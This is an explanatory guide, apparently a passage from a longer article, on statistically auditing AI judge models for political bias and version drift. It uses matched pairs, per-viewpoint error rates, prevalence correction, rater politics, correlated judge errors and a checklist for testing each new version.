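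The tester should set a margin in advance, say 0.3 points on a 10-point scale, and accept the pairs only if the whole confidence interval for the average difference between the two sides lies within it. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small group of raters would nearly always produce it.

### Analysing the pairs that split

Suppose a judge reads 200 pairs of posts, each with version A from one side and version B from the other. It flags only version A in 30 pairs and only version B in 10. In the other 160 it flags both or neither. The gap in flag rates is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 percentage points.

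McNemar's test uses only the 40 pairs that split. If the judge treated the viewpoints alike, each split would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

McNemar's statistic = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If there were no bias, a value this large would occur about once in 600 tests. The margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, so the true gap is probably between 4 and 16 points.

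A judge whose verdicts vary at random also splits pairs, but equally often in both directions. Random error therefore tends to hide a bias rather than create one, and testing more pairs makes the bias easier to detect. If 20% of pairs split, about 155 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the two directions, but a 5-point gap takes about 630 pairs.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but 40 pairs about immigration are not 40 separate pieces of evidence about politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found significant effects in all 40 of their comparisons when they treated pairs as independent, and in 38 when they allowed for similarities between pairs on the same topic. The tester should also read the split pairs. If most of the 30 concern immigration, the judge has a narrower problem than a general political lean.

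McNemar's test can detect unequal treatment but can't identify which verdict was wrong. A flag is a false alarm if neither version in the pair breaks the rule, and a missing flag is a missed violation if both do. A good test set contains both kinds of pair, because a judge can be too strict with one side, too lenient with the other, or both. If the judge gives scores instead of flags, the tester subtracts one side's score from the other's in each pair and averages the differences.

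### A worked audit of a retuned judge

Real posts from two political sides differ in topic, slang and perhaps how often they break the rules. A judge that flags one side more often may therefore be right, and an auditor needs human labels to tell whether it is.

Suppose a vendor retunes the model a platform uses to judge posts. An auditor has 500 posts from each of two viewpoints, and human raters have found 100 violations in each set.

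| Judge and viewpoint | Violations caught, of 100 | Other posts wrongly flagged, of 400 | Accuracy | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, either viewpoint | 80 | 20 | 92% | 20% |
| New judge, first viewpoint | 95 | 45 | 90% | 28% |
| New judge, second viewpoint | 75 | 5 | 94% | 16% |

Over all 1,000 posts, accuracy is 92% before and after the update, and the F1 score rises from 80% to 81%. But the new judge wrongly flags nine times as many posts from the first viewpoint as from the second, and misses five times as many violations from the second as from the first. An auditor measures this difference by calculating the judge's sensitivity (also called recall, the share of violations that it catches) and specificity (the share of non-violating posts that it doesn't flag) for each viewpoint.

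One-sided errors can do more damage than a larger number of random ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which three annotators record harmful side effects, and the drug's true effect on them is 1.0. The annotator with random errors gives an estimate of 0.62. The other two are more accurate overall, but their estimates are further from the true value. One misses side effects among treated patients and gives 0.37, and the other misses them among untreated patients and gives 1.43. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly argues that overall accuracy does not show whether models that label harmful content apply the label too often or too rarely.

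### Correcting the flag rates

Platforms often use a judge to estimate how common violations are, for instance to compare two communities. If p is the true share of posts that break the rule, the judge's flags consist of violations it caught and other posts it flagged by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity·p + (1 − specificity)·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

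*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for judge models from work that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For the new judge, sensitivity and specificity are 95% and 88.75% for the first viewpoint, and 75% and 98.75% for the second:

first viewpoint: (0.28 + 0.8875 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.8875 − 1) = 0.20

second viewpoint: (0.16 + 0.9875 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.9875 − 1) = 0.20

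Both estimates match the true rate of 20% exactly, because the error rates here come from the same posts as the flag rates. In practice, the auditor estimates error rates from a labelled sample and applies them to a much larger unlabelled collection.

An auditor who pools the two viewpoints gets a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 93.75%. The formula gives 27.6% for the first viewpoint and 12.4% for the second. The pooled correction makes the comparison worse, because it widens the gap from 12 points in the raw flag rates to 15. The old judge's error rates would give 30.7% and 14.7%, which is worse still. After an update, an operator can reuse the human labels but has to run the new judge on the labelled posts to get new error rates.

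Researchers sometimes have to assume that a model's error rates on labelled data also apply to kinds of data that weren't labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-5.4 decided whether items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no pairs of that kind. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

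The correction also fixes only the estimate of overall prevalence. The 45 harmless posts from the first viewpoint stay flagged, so it doesn't help the people who wrote them.

### What the human labels have to provide

Each viewpoint needs enough labelled violations and enough labelled harmless posts. With 100 violations, the margin of error is about 4 points if sensitivity is 95% and over 8 points if it is 75%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a correction based on 48 labelled examples per group left the difference between the two groups anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

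*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a weak judge makes this worse because the formula's denominator gets close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and a 1-point error in the flag rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimate.

The auditor needs to label harmless posts especially carefully when violations are rare. If 1% of posts break the rule, a judge with the old judge's error rates would flag 5.75% of all posts, nearly six times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that error rates measured on a convenient sample can mislead if the judge does worse on widely viewed posts. The auditor should therefore draw posts at random within each viewpoint, including posts the judge didn't flag, and give more weight to widely viewed posts if the platform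 counts views instead of posts.

Raters should not see the judge's verdict. The labelling form in the recommender study showed it, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing the verdict pulls raters towards agreeing with it. An audit done that way would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### When human raters disagree along political lines

Human labels can't show whether a judge is biased if the raters' own politics determine the labels. In the worked audit, the new judge wrongly flagged 45 posts from the first viewpoint. Suppose the raters sympathised with that viewpoint, and its opponents would label 40 of those 45 posts as violations but agree with the raters on every other post. The judge looks biased by the raters' labels, but by the opponents' labels it caught 135 of 140 violations and only 5 of its flags were wrong.

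It is better to keep every rater's label, record the rater's politics, and calculate error rates separately against each side's labels. A majority vote would hide the problem, because the outcome would depend on how many raters of each kind the auditor recruited. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar check with demographic groups. In one dataset, a model disagreed with Black raters' labels 38% of the time and with those of other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. None of the 21 tests across three datasets remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Political groups could well differ more, particularly on political posts.

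If the judge looks biased when measured against each side's labels, the finding doesn't depend on the raters' politics. If it looks biased against only one side's labels, the raters probably disagree about what the rule means, and the operator must settle that by rewriting the rule or deciding the disputed cases itself. Meanwhile, the auditor can report error rates for the posts on which both sides agree.

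Drift is easier to establish than bias because an auditor can measure it without labels. On the same 1,000 posts, the two flag rates went from 20% each to 28% and 16%. The auditor needs labels only to judge whether that change was an improvement.

### Swapping the judge

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often check a judge by having another model repeat its work. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, a study of how models answer questions about US–China disputes. They gave each model statements to agree or disagree with, in English and Mandarin, and included reversed versions so that a model that agreed with everything would average out as neutral. Answers ran from −2 (most pro-China) to 2 (most pro-US).

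A program could score 92% of the 19,712 responses directly. GPT-4o-mini judged 1,505 free-text answers, although it was one of the 11 models under study and the most pro-US of them. The researchers had a Chinese model score the same answers, and the two judges gave identical scores 97.9% of the time. A person also labelled 150 answers, chosen to include many on which the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini matched the person's label on 82.7% of these and chose the opposite side on 4.7%.

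The main protection against bias in the judge was that it decided only 7.6% of the scores. Shifting each of those by one point would move the overall average by less than 0.08, while the Chinese and US models were 0.87 apart. However, the judged answers were probably not spread evenly across models. The researchers counted 57.7% of the responses from ByteDance's Seed as neutral or refusals, so the judge could have affected that model's score much more. When they repeated the analysis without such responses, Seed scored as even more pro-China.

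Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model's two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

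Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers and those of competing models, so Anthropic had two other models regrade a sample. On even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the original verdict 94% of the time and GPT-5 92%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the results didn't depend strongly on the grader.

Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic also compared the models' average scores under different graders and found a correlation of .86 between the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and those from GPT-5. But there were only six models, and one scored far below the rest, so the correlation is weak evidence that the graders agree on the order of the top four, which were within 3 points of each other. *MIRRORBENCH*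 (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the judge could reorder closely matched models in a different task.

The regrading still showed where the graders' standards differed. The largest gap was for Llama 4, and after reading the answers, Anthropic attributed it to GPT-5's leniency towards pairs with unequal substance. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in thresholds. Anthropic took Claude's verdicts from the probabilities Claude assigned to each answer, but it couldn't get these probabilities from GPT-5, so it couldn't set both graders to the same threshold.

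### Why judges can agree and be wrong

Judges that share a bias can agree on a wrong verdict, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges share errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

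effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of .39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

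Judges can be accurate and still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, and their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Adding smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes it was worth, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was more accurate than the three leading judges on one dataset (71% against 68%) and slightly less accurate on another (91.5% against 93.3%).

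Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a tester has 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote separately produced a significant result in up to 28% of their comparisons where counting each pair once did not.

Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and another kind of judge make correlated errors. For political bias, then, the useful part of a panel's output is its disagreements, which show people where to look. The auditor also needs human labels for a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because a bias that all the judges share would lead them to agree.

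### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Matched pairs test only for biases that someone has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. The program starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. A "teacher" model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of these biases. The judge under test then chooses between the answers and explains its choice. When it picks the worse answer, the program prompts it to explain further, and the teacher uses the explanations to identify any bias that might account for the mistake.

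The program then tests each new candidate bias on different questions, which have objectively correct answers. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to appeal to the suspected bias, and the program keeps the candidate if the judge makes more mistakes than before. It adds the new biases to the list and repeats the search up to four times. The biases it found include preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly.

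Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small open models and kept between 14 and 48 biases for each. The rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 points on average, and by 11.1 points in maths. They also used the method to build a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five stronger models did no better than guessing.

The number of biases found is a poor measure of how biased a judge is. The program keeps a candidate after any rise in errors, however small, so some will pass by chance. The model with the most biases, Qwen2.5 1.5B, was already wrong 48.6% of the time on the original questions, which is close to guessing. The 6.9-point average is probably too high, since it comes from the same questions the program used to choose the biases. A judge's explanations can suggest candidates, but they often leave out what influenced the judge.

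The test questions covered knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so the search was unlikely to find a political bias. An operator could run the search on political posts, treat the results as possible biases, and then write new matched pairs to test each one.

### Testing each new version

An update can change a judge in several ways at once. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and distinguished three kinds of change.

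| What the update changed | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | The average score moves but the ranking holds | Adjust the scores |
| How the judge weighs different qualities | Items change places more than between two runs of one version | Rescore everything or keep the old version |
| Ability to tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version |

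Qwen mostly became more lenient. Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each. Gemma's average hardly moved on the main set of proposals, but its new version was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment can correct the change.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to identify which kind of change has occurred. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, and results from a small test set can be misleading. GPT-5.4 and its replacement, GPT-5.5, disagreed about which side of the cut-off a proposal fell on in 12.5% of the test items, but in 33% of the wider set. The proposals also had no political content. Ideological drift would be a change in how the judge weighs qualities, and an operator can recognise it only by comparing its judgments across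 viewpoints. The following procedure adds that comparison.

1. Save the prompt, rubric, settings and exact model version, and ask the vendor to keep that version available. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge partway through a study when its provider restricted it as a legacy model.

2. Build a test set of matched pairs, labelled posts from each viewpoint and some posts without politics. It should resemble the judge's real work, and nobody should use it to improve the prompt.

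3. Run the old version twice and the new version at least once. The difference between the two old runs shows how much change to expect from chance.

4. Check the three kinds of change in the table. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of five shifts in severity, but the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100.

5. Compare the change for each viewpoint, because an average can hide it. In the worked audit, the overall flag rate rose only from 20% to 22%, but it rose by 8 points for the first viewpoint and fell by 4 for the second, a differential shift of 12 points. Suppose the new judge added 60 flags and removed 20 in the first group, and added 20 and removed 40 in the second. The margin of error on the 12 points would then be about 4.6.

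6. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each viewpoint from the human labels. This step can also reveal a bias that both versions share, which a comparison of versions would miss.

7. Apply limits that the operator set before seeing the results. A severity shift calls for a new adjustment. In Sunkavalli's data, adjusting each version with 100 human-scored essays almost entirely removed the 133-point gap between two Claude Sonnet versions on average, though any single adjustment could be off by about 13 points. If the update treats viewpoints differently, the operator should keep the old version or send the affected posts to people.

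8. After the switch, mix items from the test set into the judge's normal work. Exam boards do the same with human graders, as Nagl describes, by hiding scripts with known scores among the rest. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains why this works with models. If more posts from one side are breaking the rules, the flag rate rises on new posts but not on the old test items. If the vendor has changed the judge without notice, the verdicts on the test items can change too.
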